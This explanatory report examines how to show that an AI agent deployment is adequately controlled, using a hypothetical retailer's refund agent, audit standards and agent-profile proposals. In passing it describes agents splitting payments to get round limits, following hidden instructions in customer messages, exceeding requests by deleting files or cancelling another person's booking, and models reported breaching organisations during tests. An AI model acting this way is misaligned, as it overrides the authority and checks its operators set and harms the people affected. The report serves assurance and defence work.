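# Showing that an AI agent deployment is adequately controlled, and why no accepted benchmark for it exists

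## What does it mean to show that an agent's controls are adequate?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, with some independence from a person. Tools are connections to other software that let the agent call a payment service, write to a file or change a program's code. An agent with access to a shop's payment system can send a customer a refund, while a chatbot can only explain the refund policy. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from chatbots because tool calls can change the state of the world. They cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents, and the payments company Stripe, which reports merging more than 1,300 agent-produced code changes each week, after human review.

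*How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a recap of an October 2025 workshop of more than 40 experts, reports no consensus on what makes an AI system "agentic". Some accounts define it by the use of tools, others by the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and still others require continual learning. The recap recommends treating agency as a matter of degree and asking what a given system can do and how it can fail, which is probably enough for judging controls.

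### Deployments and controls

A deployment is one configured agent in one organisation's environment at a given time. It includes the model (the trained network that produces the agent's decisions), the agent's instructions and tools, the credentials that give it access to other systems, the limits on its actions, the approvals it needs and the owner who is accountable for it. Two firms can therefore buy the same product and face very different risks. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent in a sealed test environment with read-only credentials poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems.

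The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops a private assurance standard for agents, also argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment is appropriately controlled. It made this argument in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance, but the argument does not depend on AIUC's credibility, because a model contains no record of what a particular firm has allowed it to access.

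In auditing, a control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted action. For example, an imaginary retailer has an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month. The agent pays refunds of up to $200 by itself and needs a person's approval for the 500 that are larger. Nobody reviews the other 9,500 before the agent pays them.

The retailer could have a preventive control in its payment system that rejects any unapproved refund above $200. A daily comparison of refunds paid against goods returned would be a detective control, which reveals wrong payments but doesn't prevent them. A procedure for recovering the money and suspending the agent's credentials would be a corrective control. Hsu and colleagues list transaction caps, logs of every tool call and the rollback of committed changes among the controls that can surround an agent, though a log reveals very little until a person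 or another system examines it.

### The auditor's three questions

Auditors were judging controls long before agents existed, and they divide the work in a settled way. They start from a control objective. The AUASB's *ASAE 3402 Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organisation* (2022), an Australian standard that follows an international one, defines this as the aim or purpose of a particular aspect of controls. For the retailer's limit, the objective might be that a person decides on every refund above $200. The auditor then asks whether the control is suitably designed, whether it is implemented and whether it is operating effectively.

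| Question | Asked of the $200 limit | How the answer could be no |
|---|---|---|
| Is it suitably designed? | If the limit worked exactly as described, would a person decide on every refund above $200? | The limit applies to single payments, so the agent can return $600 in three payments of $200. |
| Is it implemented? | Is the limit in force in the payment system that the agent uses? | The limit appears in the policy and in the agent's instructions, but the payment system accepts any amount. |
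| Is it operating effectively? | Did the limit work as designed throughout the stated period? | Engineers switched the limit off for two days during a repair, and larger refunds went out without approval. |

A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. The retailer may have a faultless design that was never built into the payment system. It may also have a limit that has held on every payment for a year but still fails its objective, because the agent has been splitting refunds into payments small enough to pass.

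The questions also differ in the time they cover. Design and implementation can be judged as of a single date, but operating effectiveness can only be judged over a period. The best-known example of this distinction is SOC 2, a type of report in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on a service provider's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, by the accounting firm Kahn Litwin, describes a Type 1 examination as an opinion on the design of controls as of a specific date, and a Type 2 examination as an opinion on design and operating effectiveness over a specified period. *ISAE 3000 Audits (SOC 2)*, by the audit firm BDO, also includes implementation in Type 1. The Type 2 review period is typically 12 months but can range from six to 18, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*.

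According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the auditor must describe the tests and their results in a Type 2 report, as well as give an opinion. A reader can therefore see how much testing supports the word "effectively" in that opinion.

A Type 1 report on the retailer dated 1 March could truthfully conclude that the $200 limit was well designed and in force. If someone raised the limit to $2,000 on 2 March, the report would still be true of 1 March but would no longer be much use. A Type 2 report for a full year would cover some 114,000 refunds that the agent paid by itself and 6,000 that needed approval, and the auditor would have to test whether the limit worked throughout the year. Even then, the conclusion would not cover anything after the last day of that year. These dates matter a great deal for agents because, as Hsu and colleagues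 observe, a model update, a new tool or a change of credentials can take a deployment outside its bounds without any explicit decision by the institution.

### What an assessor needs before starting

Assurance is a competent assessor's conclusion, reasoned from evidence, about whether a claim meets stated requirements, called criteria. The main international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial statements is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). SOC 2 reports in the United States follow American attestation standards (Wolters Kluwer, 2022), though BDO describes reports of the same kind under ISAE 3000.

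An engagement under ISAE 3000 involves at least three parties. In the example, the retailer is the responsible party and the assessor is the practitioner. The intended users, whose confidence the engagement is meant to raise, might be the bank that processes the retailer's payments or an insurer that covers its losses. The assessor can aim for reasonable assurance, which means reducing the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance leaves a higher risk, so the assessor states only whether anything came to their attention that suggests the claim is materially wrong. Neither level amounts to proof, since IAASB notes that evidence will ordinarily be "persuasive rather than conclusive". "Showing" that controls are adequate therefore means supporting that claim with persuasive evidence here.

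Before accepting an engagement, the assessor must check that certain preconditions hold. Two of them are the hardest to meet for AI agents: the criteria must be suitable, and the assessor must expect to be able to obtain the evidence needed to support a conclusion. If a precondition is not met and the parties cannot fix this, the assessor must decline the engagement unless the law requires it. If the law does require it, the assessor still may not present the result as work done under the standard.

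Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners, working in similar circumstances, would reach reasonably consistent results. "The agent's spending limits are sensible" is not reliable in this sense, and the standard expressly rules out vague descriptions of expectations. "The payment system rejects every refund above $200 that has no prior approval from a named employee" is much more reliable. It may still be incomplete, because the criteria must not omit factors that could reasonably affect the users' decisions. A bank would presumably also want to know about refunds split to avoid the $200 threshold and refunds paid to the wrong account.

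The evidence has to exist, and the assessor has to be able to get at it. If the retailer deletes its payment records after 30 days, nobody can use them to reach a conclusion about the past year, however well the limit worked. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this into a test for claims about agents. A claim is auditable only when somebody has specified:

- the policy and its version
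- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, obtainable from named writers
- the rule for deciding

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails before any records are examined. For the retailer, a claim that might pass is that every refund above $200 in March met version 3 of the refund policy, with the payment processor's and approval system's records as evidence and one confirmed exception enough to disprove it. Zhao adds that showing what an agent did requires a record of the run, because a configuration can show only what the agent could do. The method borrows the structure of an assurance engagement but leaves out sampling, materiality (how large an error has to be before it counts) and auditor independence, so its verdicts are not assurance opinions. It is still a useful filter, and many of the statements firms make about their agents would probably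 fail it.

### Which benchmark is missing

The word "benchmark" has two meanings in this subject that are easy to confuse. The IAASB defines criteria as "the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the underlying subject matter". In AI research, a benchmark is usually a set of tasks used to score a model or an agent, and "task benchmark" is a clearer name for that. A task benchmark might show that an agent resolves nine in ten simulated customer complaints, but it could not show whether this retailer's payment system enforces a $200 limit.

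There are plenty of task benchmarks but none for deployment controls, which would need shared criteria, evidence requirements and tests that any competent assessor could use to judge the controls around a particular agent. In their research, Tabassi and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that benchmark-based evaluation cannot substitute for assessment in the real setting.

An assessor can still assess a refund agent today, because ISAE 3000 permits proprietary criteria that a company sells, or criteria that the parties write for a single engagement. If criteria come from law, or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process, and are relevant to the users' needs, the assessor may presume they are suitable unless there are signs otherwise. With other criteria, the assessor has to establish suitability case by case, and the reader has to study the criteria before the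 conclusion means much. Two retailers could each hold a clean report on their refund agents under different criteria, and a bank comparing the reports might learn almost nothing about which agent was better controlled.

### Adequate for whom?

Even if the assessor answers yes to all three questions about the $200 limit, the retailer's controls may not be adequate. The agent can still pay out up to $1.9 million a month without anyone's approval, in 9,500 refunds of $200 each. If one in a hundred of those refunds were wrong, the retailer would make 95 wrong payments a month and lose up to $19,000. One company might accept that loss in exchange for quick refunds, while another, with thinner margins or a history of fraud, might not. More payment records would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how much loss to accept.

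Evidence can inform that decision by supplying the error rate, the largest possible loss and the time it takes to get money back, but someone with authority over the business still has to make it. According to AIUC, the institution, rather than the assessor or the tool provider, decides whether a deployment falls within its risk appetite, and assurance neither guarantees safety nor transfers accountability. As an assurance company, AIUC has an obvious interest in leaving that decision to others, but Hsu and colleagues divide the work in much the same way. Their method tests whether the chosen controls are real and leaves the choice of controls to the institution and its regulators. Timing also matters, because a retailer that decides how many wrong refunds it can tolerate only after seeing the results can call any result adequate.

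### The reported gap

Writing in September 2026 for MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, Hsu and colleagues report that there is "no shared framework or language" for describing, validating and benchmarking the reliability of agent deployments in financial services. They write that institutions, vendors, assessors and regulators each use their own vocabulary, and that anyone who relies on an agent depends on the judgment and self-description of the firm that deployed it.

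Their paper is a working draft, and it uses the gap it describes to argue for its own remedy, a standard form of evidence called the Agent Reliability Profile. Other work gives the complaint some support. Zhao examined current guidance on logging, documentation, evaluation and authorisation, much of it still in draft, and found nothing that specifies which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. Tabassi and colleagues warn that if benchmark performance does not reliably predict how agents behave once deployed, the evidence base for assurance or certification will remain an open challenge. An organisation can already be assessed against private standards such as AIUC's, but at least in finance, it cannot yet find any standard that the other parties have agreed to accept.

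## What must be stated about a deployment before its controls can be judged?

If the retailer told its bank that "our refund agent is safe", the claim would fail Zhao's test because nobody has said what would count against it. It is unclear whether a refund to the wrong customer, a refund paid a week late or a leaked home address would count. No record can therefore support the claim, because none could contradict it.

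Zhao's four elements (policy and version, actions and period, obtainable records with named writers, and a decision rule) give the assessor something to check, and each removes an excuse. If the assessor finds an unapproved refund of $450, a retailer that named no policy version can point to a later version that allows it. A retailer that named no period can reply that March was only a trial. If the claim names no records, the retailer can offer the agent's own log, which is weak evidence because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Without a rule fixed in advance, the retailer can call one exception in 500 a good result. Zhao therefore advises auditors to agree the rule with the operator before they examine any records.

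A checkable claim is usually much narrower than the sentence it replaces. For example, Zhao's rewrite of "a person approves every external email" no longer covers emails without attachments.

MLCommons (2025) described a case like the retailer's and asked its community what evaluations a decision-maker would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) argued that meaningful assurance needs a defined operating context, a set of permitted and prohibited actions, and a known control environment. MLCommons also sponsors the Agent Reliability Profile, which has exactly those parts, so the response is not independent support for the profile.

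### Which deployment?

A claim that a deployment is adequately controlled must identify the deployment. Hsu and colleagues require its identity to include the model version, tools, credentials, owner and date. They also require it to include where the model is hosted and the settings of its harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls.

AIUC's list is longer and includes the agent's instructions, its memory and the sources it retrieves information from. Memory seems worth including because an agent that keeps notes on past customers could behave differently in April than in March even if no one changed a setting.

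Test results for one deployment do not carry over to another with different credentials. If a copy of the refund agent with read-only access to a test system attempts a $5,000 refund and the system refuses, the assessor learns that the read-only credential works, but not whether the live payment system would refuse the same request. The test copy and the live copy therefore need separate claims, though Hsu and colleagues would let a vendor's test results serve as supporting evidence in both.

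The assessor also needs to know that the agent that ran was the one the retailer described. Zhao would check this by matching the identifiers of the model, tool definitions and controls in the run records against the versions in force. Current guidance offers little help. Zhao points out that draft documentation templates from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology cover datasets and models but leave whole systems to future work.

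### The structure of a Profile claim

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard form for the claim itself. For a deployment D, they write its scope as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

The operating boundary has five parts. The autonomy tier (T) is how much the agent does without a person. The operational design domain (O) is the setting in which the agent is meant to work. A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action the agent may and may not take. The control envelope (C) is the set of controls around the agent.

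Each part can be false. The tier is wrong if approval logs show staff approving everything without review. The domain claim is false if the agent keeps acting after leaving its domain, and the action claim is false if the agent's credentials allow a class of action outside A⁺. The control claim is false if a documented control is missing from the running system.

S(D) fixes the conditions under which the agent is supposed to be reliable, but it doesn't fix what "reliable" means. That comes from the rest of the Profile:

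P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, V sets how long the claim holds and what ends it early, and I identifies the issuer, subject and method. F is the set of floors, which are conditions the deployment must meet regardless of its average score. A retailer that filled in S(D) perfectly but set no floors would have promised almost nothing about its agent, however precisely it had described it.

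### Autonomy tiers

Hsu and colleagues adapt their tiers from automated driving. Each tier depends on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over | A refund agent at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, while a person does the task | Not applicable | Suggests a refund that an employee enters |
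| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts one by one | The person, continuously | Fills in a form when an employee asks |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person, continuously | Prepares each refund and waits for approval |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | The person, after a handoff | Pays small refunds and hands over large ones |
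| T4 | Works without approval at the time, while software blocks anything out of bounds | The system, which moves to a tested safe state | Pays refunds under a hard cap and halts if the payment data look wrong |

A deployment has the status U, for unprofiled, if nobody has specified its bounds, its fallback or the limits of its actions, even if the agent has run for a year without an incident. U is a finding against the deployment, so the institution must fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

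The tier is based on how the deployment runs in practice, so a deployment whose reviewers approve by reflex counts as T3 even if its settings require approval of every action. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 deployment with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 deployment that relies on an inattentive person. They also add six modifiers to the tier, including the sensitivity of the data and the range of people affected.

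Other schemes number their levels differently. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an engineering system that its developers consider technically capable of level A3 but deploy at A2, where it only recommends and people take every consequential action. They do this partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well. That arrangement would be T0 under the Profile and level 1 under *AI-GRACE* (2026), a rival framework. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses two separate scales, one for how independently a system acts and one for the scope of what it can do. A bank that reads "level 2" on a vendor's form therefore learns very little unless it knows which scheme the vendor used.

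### Domain and action classes

The operational design domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. The concept also comes from automated driving, where the safe level of automation depends on the driving conditions. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in financial services and leave the list open. It does not include a retailer's refund desk, and they say experts in other industries would have to write their own use cases.

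An agent should also detect when a request falls outside its domain. If a customer seeking a refund for a kettle says it burned her hand and asks for compensation, the refund agent should stop or pass the case to a person.

The draft then sorts actions into 12 classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. The examples below are the retailer's, with the draft's ratings.

| Class | Example at the retailer | How hard to undo |
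|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Look up an order | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Calculate a refund | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Draft a reply for an employee to send | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Recommend a $450 refund | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Add a note to a customer's file | Reversible |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close a complaint | Semi-reversible |
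| A7 Communicate externally | Email a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Place a temporary hold on a payment | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Pay a refund | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a tax return | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Raise its own refund limit | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12 Delegate or spawn | Give another agent its credentials | Amplifying |

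The order is not strict, since the draft rates an email (A7) as harder to undo than a bounded transaction (A8). Some actions are also hard to classify. A refund looks like A9 because it executes a payment, but an assessor who thinks the retailer could recover the money might choose A8. Nobody has yet shown that different reviewers would classify the same agent in the same way. The first phase of the authors' own programme is meant to test this.

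### Why list prohibited actions?

A list of prohibitions is useful even when the agent may do only what is on the permitted list, partly because the permitted classes are broad. In the draft's example, a coding agent may read code but may not access secrets. Both involve reading, so the permitted class alone would allow access to secrets.

The second list also gives a tester specific things to attempt, which matters because an agent can often reach more than its owner meant to permit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls everything an agent's tools, permissions and connections let it reach its "action space". *The API was built for applications*, an opinion column in SC Media, recounts how a man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent cancelled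 the place of the person ahead of him and could not restore it. A permission to "manage bookings" would arguably have covered that action. A written prohibition would not have stopped the agent, but it would have given a tester a reason to try cancelling another member's booking before the agent did.

### Actions that no single agent or step contains

Suppose the retailer divides the work among three agents. One confirms that goods were returned, another calculates the refund and writes the payment instruction, and the last submits it. None of them can pay for an invented return alone, but together they can if the first records a false return and the others rely on that record.

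For multi-agent systems, Hsu and colleagues want one claim for the whole chain that records the joint action and the points where a control could stop it. The deployment's identity then has to include how the agents communicate, who may delegate what, and how credentials pass between them. Finding the dangerous combinations of agents is probably the hard part, because ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and most of those will be harmless.

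A single agent can also get around a limit by splitting a prohibited action into several permitted ones. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) counts a run as compliant only if every step uses a permitted action, stays in its domain and satisfies every stated rule. If a $200 refund is permitted, three of them on one order would pass that test unless a rule covers the running total. *AI-GRACE* addresses this more directly by requiring the deployment decision to cover sequences of actions and total exposure.

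### Platforms that create agents continually

Making a separate claim for each agent becomes impractical when staff build agents every day. Hsu and colleagues describe a platform at Stripe where teams continuously create and modify agents, and where one agent service connects to more than a thousand skills and tools. An assessor who examined each agent separately could also miss a shared fault. If the template for credentials grants too much access, every agent built from it has the same problem, and none of their Profiles would show it.

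The draft's answer is a baseline claim for the platform, which sets a ceiling on everything built there:

- No agent exceeds a stated level of autonomy without passing a stated check.
- Software makes actions outside a stated set unavailable, so the limit does not depend on a policy.
- No session can reach data outside its authorised context.
- The platform keeps an unalterable record of what each session was able to do.

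Each agent on the platform still has its own Profile, which refers to the baseline and becomes void if the baseline fails. Passing tests cannot prove the baseline, so the draft relies mainly on the platform's design and uses adversarial tests to look for a counterexample, since one from any session disproves the baseline.

This saves a lot of repeated work, but it concentrates the risk. Hsu and colleagues concede that a defective baseline would undermine every Profile that depends on it, and that testing platform agents adversarially at scale is unsolved. The baseline also covers only containment, so a refund agent could stay below the platform's ceiling and still pay the wrong people.

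### The refund agent's claim

The retailer's claim below combines the Profile's structure with Zhao's four elements. A full claim needs both because the Profile describes the conditions under which an agent should be reliable, while Zhao's elements are used to establish what happened in a finished period.

| Part | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Refund agent, configuration 14, with its model, instructions, tools, credentials and hosting on file. The head of customer service is the owner. |
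| Period | 1–31 March, or until a material change if that comes first |
| Policy | Refund policy, version 3 |
| Tier (T) | T3. The agent pays refunds of up to $200 and hands larger or unclear cases to an employee. |
| Domain (O) | Returned goods that US consumers bought in the retailer's online shop |
| Permitted actions (A⁺) | Read orders and returns, calculate refunds, recommend refunds above $200, write case notes, tell customers the outcome, and pay refunds to the original payment method (A1, A2, A4, A5, A7 and A9) |
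| Prohibited actions (A⁻) | Pay any other account, refund more than the customer paid, take an order's total refunds above $200 without approval, change orders or its own limits, or create other agents |
| Controls (C) | The payment system enforces the $200 total and the original payment method. A named employee approves anything larger. Staff compare refunds with returned goods daily and can suspend the agent's credentials. |
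| Floors (F) | No refund breaks a prohibition. At most 50 refunds of $200 or less have no matching return. |
| Records and writers | The payment processor's refund record, the approval system's log (kept by the finance team) and the warehouse's record of returns |
| Decision rule | One confirmed breach of either floor defeats the claim. To support it, the assessor must check every refund in the processor's record against the other records. |

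The $200 limit applies to an order's total, so the agent cannot avoid it by splitting a refund. The second floor allows a loss of up to $10,000 in the month, and the retailer must accept that figure before March begins. Both of the draft's worked examples last at most one month and end early if a material change occurs.

The retailer should also state what the claim leaves out. In the draft's examples, the out-of-scope statement is longer than the claim. The claim does not cover customers whom the agent wrongly refused, because the payment processor has no record of a refund that never happened. It would still hold if a customer with five orders received $200 on each without approval. It assumes that the warehouse recorded returns correctly, and it doesn't establish whether the employee who approved a $450 refund reviewed it properly. It also excludes other countries, gift cards and the accuracy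 of the agent's messages.

Bounds like these need not make an agent less useful. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a small test in which a bounded agent completed 23 of 25 tasks, while a version with more available actions and fewer checks completed 17 and made two unsafe changes. The test is too small to show that bounds usually help.

### Can a narrow claim be true and useless?

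If the retailer claimed only that every refund above $200 had approval, the claim would cover 500 of its 10,000 monthly refunds. It could be true even if the agent sent the other 9,500 to the wrong people.

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a rating of EAL4 under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. RCPmag's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) warned that this made Windows 2000 "securable" rather than secure. The evaluators had used a set of requirements written for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community", according to METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course page. The rating could be correct and still give the owner of an internet-connected computer little idea of how well it would resist determined attackers. Hsu and colleagues cite the Common Criteria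 as a precedent for their own graded assurance, so a Profile could mislead in the same way if people quote its headline without its scope.

Assurance standards offer some protection. ISAE 3000 requires an engagement to have a rational purpose, and Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *The New Rational Purpose Requirement* explains that this depends partly on whether the scope meets the intended users' information needs. IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, lists rational purpose as a precondition alongside suitable criteria in its guidance on sustainability reports. If the bank wants to know its total losses from refunds, an assessor should therefore refuse to examine only refunds above $200. This depends on the assessor's judgment, and Chartered Accountants Worldwide worries that practitioners will have to exercise that judgment in areas where they have no prior experience, which for most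 of them presumably include AI agents.

The Profile's out-of-scope statement lists what the claim excludes. The retailer could also state how much of the agent's activity is excluded, which would help readers with no training in assurance. For example, a bank told that the claim covers 5% of refunds would know to ask about the other 95%.

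## What shows that controls are suitably designed and actually in place?

The retailer claims to have five controls: a $200 limit on each order, an employee's approval for anything larger, refunds only to the original payment method, a daily comparison with returned goods, and the ability to suspend the agent's credentials. An assessor can judge their design largely from documents, but has to examine the running system to find out whether they exist.

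### From risk to decision

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC asked institutions to keep a traceable chain from each risk to the decision it affects. The chain starts with the risk and a control objective, then a control, a test and an acceptance criterion (the result that counts as a pass). It ends with a finding, the risk that remains after any repair, and a decision to approve, restrict or stop the deployment.

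AIUC sketched the chain for an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The objective was for the agent to use only approved tools, within its assigned authority and transaction limits. The evidence included the tool's authorisation settings and limits, and records of tool calls. The table below works through two of the retailer's risks, with invented findings.

| Link | Large refund without approval | Refund for goods that never came back |
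|---|---|---|
| Risk | The agent pays more than $200 on an order and nobody approves it. | The agent pays for a return that never happened. |
| Control objective | An employee decides on every order whose refunds exceed $200. | At most 50 refunds a month have no matching return. |
| Control | The payment system rejects the payment. | Staff compare refunds with returns daily and can suspend the agent. |
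| Test | Request $201 at once, then $80 on each of three days for one order. | Work out what happens if the agent accepts every request for a day. |
| Acceptance criterion | The system pays no more than $200 on either order. | Staff suspend the agent before the 51st unmatched refund. |
| Finding | The system rejects the $201 but pays all $240, because its running total resets at midnight. | The agent pays about 300 small refunds a day, so the 51st can go out before anyone looks. |
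| Remaining risk | After a repair and a retest, an employee may still approve a bad refund. | One bad day could cost about $60,000. |
| Decision | Approve after the retest. | Withhold approval until the retailer adds a control. |

The midnight reset is a fault in how engineers built the limit, and they can fix it without changing the design. The daily comparison's problem is worse because the comparison would miss its objective even if staff did it perfectly every day. The retailer lacks a preventive control, such as a check in the payment system that the warehouse has recorded the return.

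Sometimes a risk has no objective, and so no control. For example, the retailer lets its agent email customers but has no objective covering the risk that the agent could send one customer's home address to another. An assessor can also trace a control back to the risk it addresses. If the retailer logs every tool call but can't name the risk that the log addresses, the log probably isn't working as a control.

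AIUC also asked the Board to publish a case in which an institution restricted, delayed or rejected a deployment because its evidence or controls were insufficient. This seems sensible, since readers learn little from examples that all end in approval.

### Checking for risks that nobody listed

The chain can only reveal missing controls for risks that somebody has written down, so the assessor can use a published list of threats to check for omitted risks. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* in December 2025. The table compares the list's ten threats with the controls in the retailer's claim.

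| Threat on OWASP's list | What it could mean for the refund agent | Control in the retailer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | The agent follows instructions hidden in a customer's message. | The $200 limit and the original payment method restrict the loss. |
| Tool misuse | The agent splits a large refund into small ones. | The limit applies to the order's total. |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent's credentials let it change orders. | None |
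| Supply chain weaknesses | An update to an outside tool contains hostile code. | None |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that a customer sent. | Not needed if the agent has no tool for running code |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false case note leads to wrong refunds later. | Daily comparison, after payment |
| Insecure communication between agents | A false message from another agent triggers a refund. | Not needed for a single agent |
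| Cascading failures | One fault repeats across hundreds of refunds. | Daily comparison, after payment |
| Exploitation of human trust | A persuasive summary leads an employee to approve a bad refund. | None |
| Rogue agents | The agent pursues something other than its task. | Staff can suspend its credentials once they notice. |

The row on privileges shows that none of the five controls would stop the agent from changing orders, which the retailer's claim prohibits.

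A list like this can also improve a control that already exists. Zhao points out that OWASP's entry on tool misuse calls for logging the values that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient, while a current draft standard for agent identity leaves these values out of its minimum fields. A log entry that records "refund paid" without the amount and the card would be little help in checking the $200 limit.

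OWASP's list is about security, so ordinary mistakes get much less attention. An agent that refunds the wrong item by mistake could cost the retailer as much as an attack. Covering all ten threats is therefore a reasonable minimum for a design review, but it doesn't make the design adequate.

### Where controls can sit

Hsu and colleagues catalogue 55 named controls in six layers. The examples here are for refund agents.

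- In the model, the agent flags a refund that it is unsure about.
- In the tool, the payment system refuses a refund above the limit.
- In the harness, the software that runs the agent pauses it until an employee approves.
- In the environment, network rules block every outside service except the payment processor.
- Between agents, the agent that pays refunds cannot use the warehouse agent's credentials.
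- On the platform, nobody can publish a new refund agent until it passes a required evaluation.

The last two layers apply only to systems with several agents and to agents built on a shared platform, so the retailer's single agent needs controls in at most four layers. Hsu and colleagues argue that no layer is sufficient alone because each catches different failures. The retailer relies heavily on its payment system and on staff, and names no controls in the environment layer. This partly explains why its claim doesn't cover a hostile update in an outside tool.

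The number of controls is a poor measure of how good the design is. Twenty controls could fail together if they all depend on the model detecting its own mistake, while a single cap in the payment system would still work.

### A limit in the prompt or in the payment tool?

The retailer could put the $200 limit in the agent's prompt or in the payment system. Its written policy might be the same either way, but an assessor should give much more weight to a limit in the payment system. The model processes its prompt together with the customer's messages, and anything it reads can affect whether it follows the limit. The payment system compares the amount with the limit regardless of what the model decided. An assessor can read that rule, test it by requesting a $201 refund, and expect the same result next week unless someone changes the system. Even if the agent obeyed a limit in its prompt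 a hundred times, the assessor would still not know how it would respond to the next unusual customer.

An agent can exceed its instructions even when nobody is trying to trick it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that receive a harmless request and then delete unrelated files or rewrite settings the user never mentioned. The paper treats this as an authorisation problem, distinct from a lack of skill or an attack hidden in the text the agent reads. On that view, better instructions may make such actions rarer, but the agent still has the access needed to take them.

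A limit in the payment tool has weaknesses too. The payment system can check the amount and the card, but it can't check whether a kettle is back in the warehouse unless someone connects it to the warehouse's records. The limit also applies only to payments made through that tool. If the agent has another tool that issues store credit, it could give away $500 without using the payment system.

Many business systems also have an override for emergencies. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a task benchmark with 97 workplace scenarios, simulates several such systems. Its approval tool has an override option and its software-release tool has an emergency option that skips the usual check, but its tool for refunds and payouts has neither. Every override requires a reason, but an agent can give one as easily as an employee can. If the retailer's payment system has an override, the assessor needs to know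 whether the agent's credentials let the agent use it.

The instruction is still worth keeping because it should reduce the number of attempts that reach the payment system, and it can cover rules that software cannot easily check, such as how to treat an upset customer. But it shouldn't be the main evidence that a spending limit exists.

### Comparing documents with the running system

Once the design looks sound, the assessor has to check that the controls are in place by comparing the refund policy and system descriptions with the settings, credentials and tool list that the live agent uses. A saved configuration file is only partial evidence, because engineers may have changed the running system since they saved the file.

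Hsu and colleagues want every important fact in a Profile to carry a mark that shows where it came from. The retailer's $200 limit could receive any of the five marks:

- Measured: a tester requested a $201 refund and the payment system refused it.
- Read from configuration: the live payment system's limit is set to $200.
- Taken from a document: the signed refund policy sets a limit of $200.
- Attested: the head of customer service has signed a statement that the limit is in force.
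- Absent: nobody can supply any support for the limit.

The marks keep readers from mistaking a statement in a policy for an observed fact. They are ordered roughly from stronger to weaker evidence, though a careless measurement can be weaker evidence than a careful reading of the settings. For example, if the tester used an administrator's account instead of the agent's credentials, the result might not apply to the agent.

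The sources can also contradict each other. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that allows only read access while the deployed credential can write. They would record this as an open conflict and then test what the credential can do. At the retailer, such a conflict could defeat a different control, the rule against excessive refunds, even while that rule is in force. Suppose the policy gives the agent read-only access to orders, but its credential can change them. If the payment system uses the order to look up what the customer paid, the agent could raise that price and refund more than the customer spent.

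Hsu and colleagues describe a tool, the Profile Builder, that would make these comparisons by reading an institution's documents and settings and listing conflicts and unsupported facts. A named owner would then review and sign the result. The tool runs no tests, so the resulting Profile can show only what the institution believes it has deployed. The owner may also accept a conflict instead of fixing it, so a reader has to look at the open conflicts as well as the signature.

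Isolation is one example of a control worth measuring. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Evaluations of this kind should keep a model's attacks inside a test environment. A document describing that isolation would have shown what Anthropic intended, but not that the isolation existed. A tester can check the isolation by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the model starts.

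### Can simple rules find excess permissions?

One person can read through a refund agent's permissions in an afternoon, but a platform with more than a thousand tools needs a faster method. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simple rules could help, using 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. Each record pairs a task or role with the capabilities that the configuration declares, and a method has to flag those that the task doesn't need. One method combines five rules that draw on OWASP guidance, and the paper compares it with a trivial policy of flagging every capability.

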